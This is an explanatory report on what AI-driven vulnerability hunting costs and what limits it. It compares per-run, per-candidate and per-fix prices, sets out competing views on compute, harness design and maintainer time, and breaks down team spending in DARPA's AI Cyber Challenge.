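# The Cost, Compute Scaling and Throughput of AI-Driven Bug Hunting

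## What counts as a finding and what counts as its cost

AI-driven bug hunting is the use of large language models, programs trained to read and write text and code, to search software for vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to break a program's security, for instance to crash a server remotely or read another user's files. A flaw that nobody can use in that way is only a bug. Automated tools have searched for both for decades, but language models have expanded what these searches can find. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

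Companies and research groups that run AI bug searches often publish the cost. The figures range from a few cents to about $20,000, but they are hard to compare because the bills cover different things and are divided differently. One operator divides its bill by the number of programs it searched, another by the number of bugs it found.

### How an agent hunts a bug

An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, gets the result, and chooses the next action. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers use an agent to look for vulnerabilities. They start it in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection, which holds the target program and its source code. A one-paragraph prompt essentially asks it to find a security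 vulnerability. The agent reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what might be wrong, and runs the program to test it, adding debugging code where that helps. It repeats these steps as often as it needs to, then either reports that no bug exists or writes up a flaw with the steps to reproduce it. One such session is called a run. A possible vulnerability reported in a run is called a candidate until someone checks it.

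A toy program in Lu and Chen (2026), *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, illustrates a hypothesis. The program reads a message whose first byte selects a mode and whose second byte gives a length, n. In mode 1 it copies the next n bytes into a space that holds eight. The code checks that the message has n bytes to copy but never compares n with eight. An agent that reads the copy and the check together can work out that any n above eight writes past the end of the space. The shortest message that does so has eleven bytes: the mode, the length 9, and nine bytes of filler. An agent that reads only the copy misses the mode condition, and its test messages may never reach the flaw.

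A proof of vulnerability is an input that makes the program fail in a way that demonstrates the flaw. The agent has to run the program on that input, but a program that writes one byte past the end of a buffer may continue with no visible error. Researchers therefore build the target with a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which checks memory accesses while the program runs and stops it at an illegal one. Such a tool is a crash oracle, meaning that it determines whether a memory error occurred without relying on human or model judgment.

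A crash oracle provides very good evidence of a bug but weaker evidence of a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported to the makers of the Firefox browser were real. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) counts 22 vulnerabilities among the same 112 reports. Both counts can be right, because an attacker may be unable to reach or exploit an illegal memory access. Crash oracles also miss the whole class of flaws that don't cause a crash. For example, a web shop might let one customer open another's invoices without crashing, and only someone who knows what the shop is supposed to allow can identify that as a flaw.

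Crash oracles come from an older technique, fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of generated inputs and checks for failures. Fuzzing doesn't require understanding the code, which keeps its cost low but also limits what it can find. FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every major video service uses, is a frequent target of fuzzing. Its decoder for one common format numbers the pieces of each frame and uses 65,535 to mean "no piece here". In a frame with 65,536 pieces, a real piece gets that number, and the decoder then writes outside its memory. Ordinary videos have a handful of pieces per frame, so random changes to them are unlikely to produce such a frame. Fuzzers and human reviewers missed the flaw for 16 years before Mythos Preview found it.

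The software around the model, which engineers call a harness, chooses the code to examine, supplies the tools and checks the results. Anthropic's simple harness assigns each agent a different file, so that hundreds of runs do not all find the same bug, and uses a final agent to filter out trivial reports. Some structure of this kind seems necessary. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, began by pointing an ordinary coding agent at whole repositories. This produced findings but no meaningful coverage, in part because coding agents pursue one hypothesis at a time.

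### Tokens and the price of a run

Model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. (Individuals can pay a fixed monthly subscription instead, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains, and then a single run has no price of its own.) The inference cost of a run is the price of the tokens that the model reads and writes in the course of it. Pesoli and colleagues put the cost of generating candidates into a formula, which in words is:

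cost = runs × (tokens read × price per token read + tokens written × price per token written) + tools

"Tools" here means everything that does not come in tokens, such as building the program, running it in isolation and storing the results.

The prices in the formula depend on how the operator buys, so two operators with equal token counts can end up with very different bills. Anthropic's rate card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and half that for work submitted in batches. Because a model keeps no memory between requests, an agent typically resends the session so far with every new step. The provider can store that history and charge less for reading it again. On Mythos 5.1 the reduced rate is 2.5% of the normal one, according to Anthropic's pricing page, and it combines with the batch discount. Without the batch discount, rereading a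 history of 100,000 tokens costs $1 at the full price and 2.5 cents from storage.

Bug-hunting agents use most of their tokens reading code and reasoning about it. Lu and Chen ran four agents on ten tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities in real C and C++ projects, with and without various cost-saving methods. The 200 runs used 776.6 million tokens, or almost four million each. Finding and understanding the relevant code took 43.1% of the tokens, and reasoning about the flaw and how to trigger it took another 17.3%. Results also depended heavily on the harness. Two of the agents used the same model, but without any cost-saving method, one crashed the target in all ten tasks, while the other crashed it in only five and cost nearly six times as much. Lu and Chen suspect that the worse agent threw away history it later needed, though they cannot isolate the cause with one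 run per task.

### From a run to an installed fix

Several things have to happen before a candidate makes anyone safer. Somebody has to confirm it, with a reproducible test or through a competent reviewer, and check that it doesn't duplicate another candidate. Triage means deciding whether a report is real, new and serious enough to act on. The finder then reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, the person responsible for the project and often an unpaid volunteer, so that it can be fixed before attackers learn of it. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. Carlini and colleagues commit to publishing details no later than 135 days after the report. Finally, the maintainer has to write and release a fix, and users have to install it.

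Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of these stages for its own search of open-source software. By November 2, 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of those and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and released fixes for 629 of the flaws. Anthropic says the numbers drop steeply from stage to stage because checking and fixing flaws takes human effort.

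"Confirmed" findings on Anthropic's dashboard include duplicates and real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers without an outside firm's check, so they are not simply a subset of the confirmed findings. Duplicates can also distort the counts for later stages. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many findings it had reported were copies of its other findings. The dashboard counts a fix once the maintainer releases it, and has no figure for how many users have installed one.

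Even with an automatic test, the cost per finding depends on what counts as a finding. Lu and Chen score each run by two rules. Under the looser rule, a run succeeds if its input crashes the vulnerable version of the program. The stricter rule also requires the repaired version to run normally on the same input, which suggests that the agent hit the flaw the benchmark targets rather than another one. One agent, Codex, scored eight out of ten by the looser rule and five by the stricter. The money spent was the same, so each finding cost 60% more under the stricter rule. The looser rule is also defensible, since a crash from another defect is still a discovery.

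### One bill, four prices

The cost per item at any stage is the total spending, including failures, divided by the number of items that reach that stage. In a hypothetical campaign, a company makes 1,000 runs at $20 each. Nine hundred produce nothing, and the other 100 produce one candidate each. After reviewers remove errors and duplicates, 50 confirmed vulnerabilities remain. The company reports all 50, and maintainers have so far fixed five.

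| Stage | Number reaching it | $20,000 divided by that number |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 1,000 | $20 |
| Candidate | 100 | $200 |
| Distinct confirmed vulnerability | 50 | $400 |
| Released fix | 5 | $4,000 |

All four prices are correct, but they measure different things. The price per run is useful for setting a budget but doesn't reflect results. The price per candidate is misleading. pwnkit's *Cost per Flag* (2026), a post by the makers of a security-testing tool, points out that cost per finding falls as a scanner gets noisier. If the company loosened its instructions and the same runs produced 1,000 candidates, its price per candidate would fall to $20 even if the runs found no more real flaws.

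pwnkit prefers to divide by solved benchmark challenges, where the right answer is fixed in advance. That works well on a benchmark. In real software nobody has the list of answers, so the nearest equivalent is the distinct confirmed vulnerability, and somebody has to do the confirming.

The price per fix best reflects what the public gets for the money, but it changes over time. Maintainers may repair another 20 of the 50 flaws by the following spring, which would bring the price down to $800 with no further spending on the search. Pesoli and colleagues offer a formula for the cost of an accepted fix that avoids this problem but is less realistic. It adds the costs of preparing evidence and of the maintainer's time to the cost of the search, then divides by the number of genuine vulnerabilities, so it is accurate only if every genuine vulnerability gets fixed. In the invented campaign, it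 would put the model's share of the cost of each fix at $400, a tenth of what each fix has cost so far.

Leaving out failures is the easiest way to report a low cost. Carlini and colleagues mention a run that cost under $50 and found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, but they add that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because it took a thousand runs to find the flaw. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) has a milder version of the problem. It reports three averages for one experiment: 8.9 cents per package examined, 8.4 cents per package when counting only packages with a successful attack, and 5.0 cents per working attack, since some packages yielded several. The 8.4-cent figure omits the money spent on packages where the system failed.

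### What published prices leave out

The reported cost of a finding may omit failed runs, which can cost more than successful ones. In one setting of *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a test of agents that reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel, the most expensive failure cost $31.30 and the most expensive success cost $14.30. An agent can stop once it has found the flaw, but otherwise it may keep going until it runs out of time or money.

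Prices rarely include the work of building the harness. Pesoli and colleagues argue that this omission hides part of what the buyer is paying for, because when engineers build a harness around one type of bug, some of the system's skill comes from their work rather than from the model. The same system may then do poorly on other types. Prices also tend to leave out computing other than the model's. Lu and Chen are unusually careful to count failed runs and the charges for helper models, but even they leave out the servers that verified each crash.

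The human part of the cost is expert review and repair. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that prompting a model to find a "problem" is cheap, but responding to the result is slow and expensive for the project that receives it. A maintainer who gets a plausible report may have to reconstruct unfamiliar code, work out which versions the flaw affects, check the side effects of a patch and coordinate a release. A company's payroll covers those hours, but volunteers do the work on evenings and weekends, and no invoice records their time.

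Pesoli and colleagues want every published campaign to state how many runs it made, what the failed runs cost, how much engineering effort it took, and how many hours reviewers and maintainers spent. pwnkit gives some ordinary reasons why operators do not publish even what they spent on models. Correct accounting is laborious, and some operators get private discounts that an outsider could not reproduce.

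### List price and the provider's own cost

"Cost" has a further ambiguity when the operator also makes the model. It can mean the list price a customer pays or the much smaller amount the provider spends on chips, data centres and electricity. Anthropic's filing for its share sale shows revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and $2.38 billion spent on serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that this leaves about 85 cents of each dollar for training, research, partners' fees and everything else. At that average, model use with a list price of $20,000 would cost the company around $3,000 to supply. This is a rough guide, since the average covers every model and every kind of customer.

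The provider's own cost also depends on how it buys computing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. The company says this computing costs "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. There is also a case for using the list price even for a provider's in-house searches, because Anthropic says that customers want more computing than it has, so a bug hunt on its own machines may use capacity it could have sold. The provider's cost does not change the bill for a maintainer or company deciding whether to pay for its own search.

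## Four views of what limits AI bug hunting

People who run AI bug hunts and people who receive the results disagree about what limits the work. Some say the limit is computing power, some say it is the quality of the harness, and others say it is the time experts have to check and fix flaws. A fourth group thinks operators have published too little for anyone to know. The disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to spend additional money on more runs or on paying maintainers.

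### Computing power

If computing power is the limit, whoever pays for more runs will find more vulnerabilities. Few people say this so directly, but Anthropic's researchers make most of the claims it depends on. One is that searching no longer takes much human skill. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found almost all of its vulnerabilities with no human help after the opening prompt. Anthropic engineers without security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack in the morning.

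Another premise is that more runs are easy to add, since each agent gets its own file. The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug, and the agents start with the highest-rated files. A bigger budget lets them search more of the lower-rated ones.

The argument also holds only if the code that human reviewers skip contains bugs worth finding. Reviewers have limited hours, so they tend to skip code that they assume someone has already checked. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Its file-sharing server copied data from an incoming message into a space with 96 bytes left, but the only length check allowed up to 400. This is an ordinary mistake, much like the one in the toy program above, but it let an attacker anywhere on the internet take full control of the machine. Mythos Preview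 found and exploited it after several hours of scanning hundreds of files. Carlini and colleagues conclude that scale lets them search "essentially every important file".

DARPA, the US military's research agency, bases its argument on price. In its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025, teams built systems to find and repair flaws without human involvement. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) describes existing methods as slow, expensive and dependent on a limited workforce. It compares the contest's average cost of about $152 per task with bug bounties, the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest, told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency had never expected such a technical miracle to be "economically feasible at the same time".

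The comparison with bounties makes AI systems look better than they are, because companies pay bounties for valid flaws in real software, while contest tasks were exercises, usually built around planted flaws, that a system could fail. The case for computing power also leaves out how quickly returns fall. A thousand runs may find dozens of flaws, but we can't tell from that what the next thousand would find.

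### The search system

Stanislav Fort is the chief scientist of AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues that "the moat is the system, not the model", where a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Fort splits bug hunting into separate jobs: choosing which code to examine, spotting what is wrong with it, telling real flaws from false alarms, writing a repair and sometimes building an attack. Fort finds that no model is best at all of these, and that a small, cheap model is good enough for some of them. In AISLE's tests, all eight inexpensive models spotted the FreeBSD flaw once researchers showed them the function that contained it.

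An operator with a cheap, adequate model can afford to run it on all the code, instead of guessing where to use an expensive one. Fort expects many adequate models searching everywhere to outperform one brilliant model searching only where the operator guesses. On this view, models are plentiful, and bug hunting is limited by the security knowledge built into the harness and the trust of the maintainers who receive the findings.

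The tests gave the models the right function, so they didn't have to find it themselves, and Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what these models would do alone. AISLE then ran a small model over the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, without that help. *System Over Model* reports that this found new bugs, some of which maintainers have confirmed, though people and stronger AI tools first had to review the most promising candidates.

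In *Revelio*, Hou, Wang, Lyu and colleagues make a similar case with a system that divides the work between two models. The cheaper model reads every file and lists possible flaws. After some filtering, the stronger model tries to write an input for each remaining candidate that triggers a crash oracle. For about $300, Revelio searched nine projects that had already been heavily fuzzed and found flaws that maintainers confirmed. Hou and colleagues conclude that finding real flaws takes a good harness and doesn't require "a secret model".

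The security firm Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's contest, reached this position earlier. Its lead designer, Michael Brown, explains the approach in *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Brown thought it far too much to ask a model to find a flaw, prove it and fix it without a mistake, so the team split the problem into five or six parts and picked the best technique for each. Models were poor at writing inputs that crash a program, and fuzzers were good at it but slow, so the team had a model write starting inputs for the fuzzer. Trail of Bits adds that its entry used only non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through a problem at length and so use fewer tokens.

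Trent Brunson, the firm's research director, also worries about paying for tokens without a plan. He told Cybersecurity Dive that using Claude to hunt for bugs is like eating at a fancy restaurant with no prices on the menu. A company might spend $50,000 or more before it notices, and find bugs of little value.

Some of Trail of Bits' evidence points the other way. In a section headed "LLMs are money well-spent", Trail of Bits (2025) notes that the top two teams in the contest spent the most on language models. Brown also grants that newer models can now break down large problems by themselves. This is a serious concession, because it means that models can now do some of what had to be engineered into a prize-winning system in 2025. Anthropic's harness of April 2026 was quite simple, and its agents wrote their own crashing inputs.

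The gap between Lu and Chen's two agents, which use the same model, shows that harnesses still matter. But engineers may have to rebuild that advantage with each generation of models. The companies involved also have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells the model and AISLE builds the system around it.

### Expert time

Maintainers have to handle the reports that bug finders send. Daniel Stenberg founded and still leads curl, a data transfer tool and library with perhaps thirty billion installations. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the work that each report brings him, from checking the claim to writing a patch and a public explanation. This work takes no less time when the finder's tokens get cheaper.

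During 2025, curl received a flood of AI-generated junk reports. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) says that better reports have replaced them, in greater numbers. This hasn't solved the problem, because the new reports are detailed and plausible enough to need a proper investigation. Even the person who knows the code best can find it hard to reach a verdict. Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of April 18, 2026 mentions a flaw that he first confirmed as a vulnerability and then decided was "just a bug".

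Staff at OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, say in Infosecurity Magazine that about nine in ten of the reports they receive don't lead to a published vulnerability, but that these take about as much expert attention as the real ones. Some take more, because it is often harder to show that a flaw can't be exploited. One working attack is enough to confirm a report, but to reject it an engineer has to rule out every route an attacker might take.

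Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks duplication makes things worse. He complained in May 2026 that the kernel's security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same things with the same tools, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. People searching separately may each pay to find the same flaw, and the maintainers have to deal with every copy. Torvalds wants reporters to add value by writing patches, according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. Christopher Robinson, the Open Source Security Foundation's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that open-source maintainers in general now face an influx of relevant findings as well as poor ones.

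Anthropic has come to agree. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a May update on the programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. It says that progress in software security used to depend on how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. In November, Anthropic still described human triage and review as "the rate limiting step". Anthropic has an interest in saying this, because it implies that its model has made finding flaws easy, but maintainers describe the same bottleneck and gain nothing by praising the model.

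The shortage of experts mainly limits defenders. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, can ignore the other findings, and doesn't have to write advisories or test patches. For attackers, computing power and the quality of the harness may still be the main limits.

### Too little published data

Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on computer security, was suspicious of Anthropic's May update. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) accepts that the project is finding many vulnerabilities and that some are dangerous. But he found it weird that almost none had a patch, and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data". His main complaint is that Anthropic won't release the details and expects the public to trust it. He also objects that the press repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically, until it became common wisdom that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better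 than other models, a claim he calls "just not true".

The lack of data also weakens that last statement. Chris Drake, a reader, pointed out in a comment on the post that nobody can rule out Mythos's superiority without the data Anthropic is withholding. Anthropic had given fairly ordinary reasons for the shortage of patches in its update: many reports were still within the usual 90-day period for a fix, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and others are overloaded. By November, about one in eight of the reported flaws had a released fix.

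Anthropic has good reason to keep details of unfixed flaws secret, since they would help attackers. Carlini and colleagues admit that this secrecy makes some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they publish hashes of certain unreleased documents. A hash is a short code computed from a document's full text. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash and check that the text hasn't changed. This prevents the company from making up a finding afterwards, but it doesn't show that the flaw is serious or how many runs it took to find.

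In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, examines the records Anthropic does release. Garrity reports that maintainers rate the flaws as less severe than Claude does, and that Anthropic's totals don't match one another. Garrity considers AI tools very valuable for finding flaws, but wants to know whether attackers can reach the faulty code and whether the problem falls within what the project promises to protect. Without those answers, readers can't tell whether a thousand findings are all urgent or mostly minor.

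The other disputes are hard to settle when operators don't report the number of runs or the hours experts spent, because outsiders can't tell whether more money, a better harness or more reviewers would have helped most.

Some evidence doesn't depend on the operators' claims. The research group Epoch AI counted entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In June 2026, the number rated high or critical was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the Mythos announcement. Together with the maintainers' accounts, this makes it hard to dismiss the surge in discoveries as publicity. The count doesn't show what a discovery costs or how much of the rise is due to any one model.

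### Where the views are compatible

Much of the disagreement is about different stages of the same process. Leaving aside any backlog, the monthly number of fixes can't exceed the capacity of the slowest stage:

fixes per month = the smallest of (real flaws found, real flaws experts can confirm, flaws maintainers can repair)

Computing power can limit AI bug hunting in one project and expert time can limit it in another. Suppose a search finds 200 real flaws a month in a popular project, where reviewers can confirm 50 and maintainers can repair 10. Doubling the search budget or hiring more reviewers would produce no more fixes. In a neglected project, the search might find 5 flaws a month while maintainers could repair 10, so more runs would lead to more fixes.

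The formula is too simple in one way, because the quality of the search affects the later stages. Experts spend less time on each report when the harness attaches a proof of vulnerability and a tested patch, and they lose time when it sends false alarms. So better engineering can increase both the number of flaws found and the number that people can handle.

Advocates of computing power and advocates of search systems also share some common ground. Anthropic's harness ranks files and filters reports, which is the kind of structure AISLE recommends. Hou and colleagues took inspiration from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that general methods backed by more computing eventually beat handcrafted expertise. Revelio therefore reads every file rather than relying on rules about where to look. Fort says a search's results depend on several inputs,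 including the intelligence behind each token, the number of tokens a dollar buys and the expertise in the harness, and calls the two approaches "complementary, not competing". The two camps still disagree about how much extra reading by a cheap model makes up for its weaker reasoning.

Expert time might not always be the limit. If models could check and repair flaws reliably enough for maintainers to trust them, spending on compute would buy fixes as well as candidate flaws. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic may eventually have to relax its requirement for human review. Doing so could simply shift the checking to maintainers.

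### The questions that divide them

Five questions would do most to settle what remains in dispute.

1. **What does a distinct confirmed vulnerability cost, once failed runs are included?** A low price across many kinds of software would support the claim that bugs can be bought. If the price depended mostly on who built the harness, that would favour AISLE's position. DARPA's cost per task can't decide the matter, because a task is not a confirmed vulnerability.

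2. **How quickly do returns fall as spending rises?** By October 2025, curl's team had worked through 809 potential issues from two companies' AI tools, about 15% of which were real problems. In *Daniel's week* of October 17, 2025, Stenberg thought that most of the easy fixes were done and saw "a diminishing return". A year later, Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced a release that would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them of high severity. Returns had fallen for one set of tools, but plenty of flaws remained for newer tools and a larger crowd of searchers.

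3. **Can a better system replace a stronger model?** AISLE says that it found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished there, but any second search might catch something the first one missed. In an Anthropic test, Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs, while the older Opus 4.6 managed none with the same number of runs. Equal runs don't mean equal spending, however. A fairer test would give both approaches the same code and the same budget, and count their false alarms.

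4. **How much does it cost to confirm a finding?** A crash oracle keeps this cheap for memory errors, but experts have to judge flaws that cause no crash. If most of the remaining flaws are of that kind, expert time will matter more as the search goes on.

5. **Can fixing speed up?** In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, its customers used a Claude model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because the companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. If so, money for maintainers could relieve much of the bottleneck. Stenberg has asked the companies that rely on curl to fund more developers, but he doesn't expect much to change.

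## What DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge paid per vulnerability

The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is one of the best sources for the price of a confirmed vulnerability, because the organisers recorded what every team spent and planted most of the flaws themselves. Few AI bug hunts have both complete spending records and a known number of flaws to find. DARPA's headline figure was about $152 per task, but the seven teams together spent about $6,600 for each planted flaw that at least one of them found. Most of the money went on renting computers, not on language models.

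### How the final worked

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of the contest, describes the final, in which seven teams from a field of 42 ran their systems on 53 challenges for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial language models. Zhang's co-authors include people who ran the contest and members of three competing teams, including the winner, Team Atlanta. They had unusually good access to the records, but they aren't disinterested.

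Each challenge was a copy of a real open-source project, such as curl or the network analyser Wireshark. A system had 12 hours to search all of the project's code in a full scan, or six hours to search one recent change in a delta scan. Five of the 53 challenges lacked the small test programs that a fuzzer needs to feed inputs into the code, and didn't count towards the scores. That left 16 full scans and 32 delta scans.

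The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand and modelled them on past flaws, so that no language model could have seen them in training. But planting flaws made the task easier in some ways. Thirty of the 63 planted flaws were in delta scans, where the systems knew roughly where to look because the changes containing the flaws were only 163 to 1,407 lines long. A few planted flaws were backdoors that contained the word "flag", as in hacking games, and a system could repair these by deleting the backdoor.

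Four kinds of submission earned points:

- A proof of vulnerability earned one or two points.
- A patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working earned three to six.
- A correct verdict on a warning from a conventional code scanner earned up to one.
- A bundle, which linked the submissions about one flaw, earned up to seven, but a wrong link could lose as many.

The organisers weighted these by how much developer time each would save or waste. A submission earned full points at the start of a challenge and half at the deadline. A team that was wrong half the time on a challenge lost only 6% of its points for that challenge. A correct proof that repeated an earlier one carried no accuracy penalty, so every team submitted its proofs as soon as it had them.

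Cost didn't count toward the score, so the teams had no reason to save money within their budgets. Their bills show how much the systems cost when their builders cared mainly about winning.

### Why the totals differ

DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws, and Axios and other outlets reported that the teams had found 77% of them and patched 61%. DARPA later corrected the total to 63. The teams' results stayed at 54 flaws found and 43 patched, but the shares rose to 86% and 68%. The corrected press release wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, when it is a share of all 63. The teams patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

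Even the count of 63 depends on whether repeats of the same mistake are counted separately. Five of the planted flaws were the same mistake in one function of shadowsocks-libev, a tool for getting around internet censorship, and differed only in their line numbers. Several teams' systems treated them as one flaw and lost points for it. A maintainer might well do the same, which would reduce the count to 59.

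The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, six in C code and 12 in Java. Zhang and colleagues list 25, in ten projects, of which the teams patched 12. OpenSSF reports that Ada Logics, a security firm that checked the findings before they went to maintainers, reproduced and confirmed 27. None of these sources explains the differences. DARPA's count dates from its announcement, when disclosure was still under way, so later checking may account for some of the increase.

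Many of the real flaws look fairly mild. Of the 15 Java flaws that Zhang and colleagues list, 14 make a program run out of memory or nest its function calls too deeply. An attacker could perhaps use such a flaw to crash a service, but probably not to take it over.

### What each team spent and found

Zhang and colleagues report how many distinct proofs each team submitted and what share were accurate. Multiplying these gives the number of accurate proofs in the table. The last column is each team's total spending divided by that number.

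| Team | Cloud | Models | Total | Score | Accurate proofs | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 392.8 | 43 | $2,400 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | 219.4 | 28 | $1,410 |
| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | 210.7 | 34 | $935 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | 153.7 | 28 | $2,690 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | 135.9 | 28 | $2,060 |
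| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | 105.0 | 41 | $970 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 | 9.6 | 1 | $7,800 |
| All seven | $276,600 | $78,800 | $355,500 | 1,227.1 | 203 | $1,750 |

The 203 proofs represent fewer than 203 distinct flaws, because several teams often found the same one. The cost per proof is a high estimate of the cost of finding a flaw, since the same money also paid for patches, verdicts and bundles.

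The teams paid between about $900 and $2,700 per proof, apart from Lacrosse, whose system broke down early. Team Atlanta, the winner, was among the more expensive. 42-b3yond-6ug spent less than 40% as much as Team Atlanta and made only two fewer accurate proofs, but it came sixth because it submitted hardly any patches. A buyer who only wanted to find flaws would rank the systems quite differently than the judges did.

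### Computers cost more than models

Cloud computing accounted for 78% of the spending. The systems had to compile large projects, run fuzzers on many machines at once and test their patches, and token costs don't include any of this work. Trail of Bits was the only team that spent more on models than on cloud computing.

The large computing bill makes the contest hard to compare with later campaigns in which a single agent reads code and writes its own tests. It also makes it harder to attribute the vulnerabilities found to model spending alone. Zhang and colleagues note that the teams' ranking by model spending almost matches their ranking by score, with only Theori and Fuzzing Brain swapped. But 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied mainly on conventional fuzzing, spent only $1,100 on models and produced the second-highest number of accurate proofs. Model spending seems to have mattered more for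 patches, which earned more points.

Even that link is uncertain because there were only seven teams. A system that crashes stops scoring and may also stop buying tokens, so its score and token spending would fall together even if tokens had no effect on the score. Shellphish, which came fifth, said afterwards that it had configured its model budget incorrectly.

The teams together spent 38% of the $945,000 available to them, and none ran out of money. Team Atlanta came closest to its limits, using 87% of its cloud budget and 59% of its model credits. The teams would therefore probably not have found many more flaws in this contest with bigger budgets.

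### Where the $152 comes from

DARPA's press release does not define the "task" in its $152 figure. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's Daniel Stenberg says the organisers' website uses the word for the challenges themselves, of which curl had five. In that sense, $152 would be the price of searching one project. That would be far too low, because seven teams with 53 challenges each make 371 attempts, or about $970 per attempt.

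News reports describe the $152 figure in other ways. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) calls it the cost of each successfully completed task. A heading in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* calls it "$152 Per Fix", which would make it the cost of a patch.

Carney's slides for the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, define the figure most clearly, as a cost of about $152 per "task success (PoV, Patch, SARIF, or a Bundle)". PoV means proof of vulnerability, and SARIF is the file format of the scanner warnings. Kathleen Fisher, who directs the DARPA office behind the contest, also gives the cost as "$152 per successful task" in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025). The figure therefore averages four very different products, with a working patch and a correct assessment of somebody else's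 warning each counting as one success.

It is still unclear how many successes the $152 figure is based on. Carney's slides list total spending of $359,000, slightly more than the sum of the teams' bills in Zhang and colleagues' study. Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions of all four kinds after removing duplicates, and about 430 of those were correct.

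The systems submitted many duplicates. Including these, they submitted 2,519 proofs, 283 patches, 48 verdicts and 99 bundles. Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw. DARPA may have counted repeats as successes, but neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues say so. The organisers have published their scoring software in AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive*. But according to Zhang and colleagues, DARPA had not yet released the full competition data, and outsiders can't repeat the calculation without it.

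The price varies widely depending on what the $359,000 is divided by. Only the price in the first row below comes from DARPA; the others are calculated from the published counts.

| What counts as a success | Number | Price of each |
|---|---|---|
| A "task success", by DARPA's figure | about 2,360 (implied) | $152 |
| A correct submission of any kind, without duplicates | about 430 | about $830 |
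| An accurate proof, counted separately for each team | 203 | about $1,800 |
| A distinct flaw, planted or real (using the count of 25 real ones) | 79 | about $4,500 |
| A distinct planted flaw found | 54 | about $6,600 |
| A distinct planted flaw patched | 43 | about $8,300 |

The price per distinct planted flaw comes closest to what an outsider would want to know, the cost per confirmed vulnerability, but it is too high for a buyer who plans to run only one system. It includes seven searches of the same code, most of which found flaws that another team also found. The cost per proof for a typical team, somewhere between $900 and $2,700, is a better guide for that buyer. Theori's $935 alone would be misleading because nobody knew beforehand which system would be cheapest.

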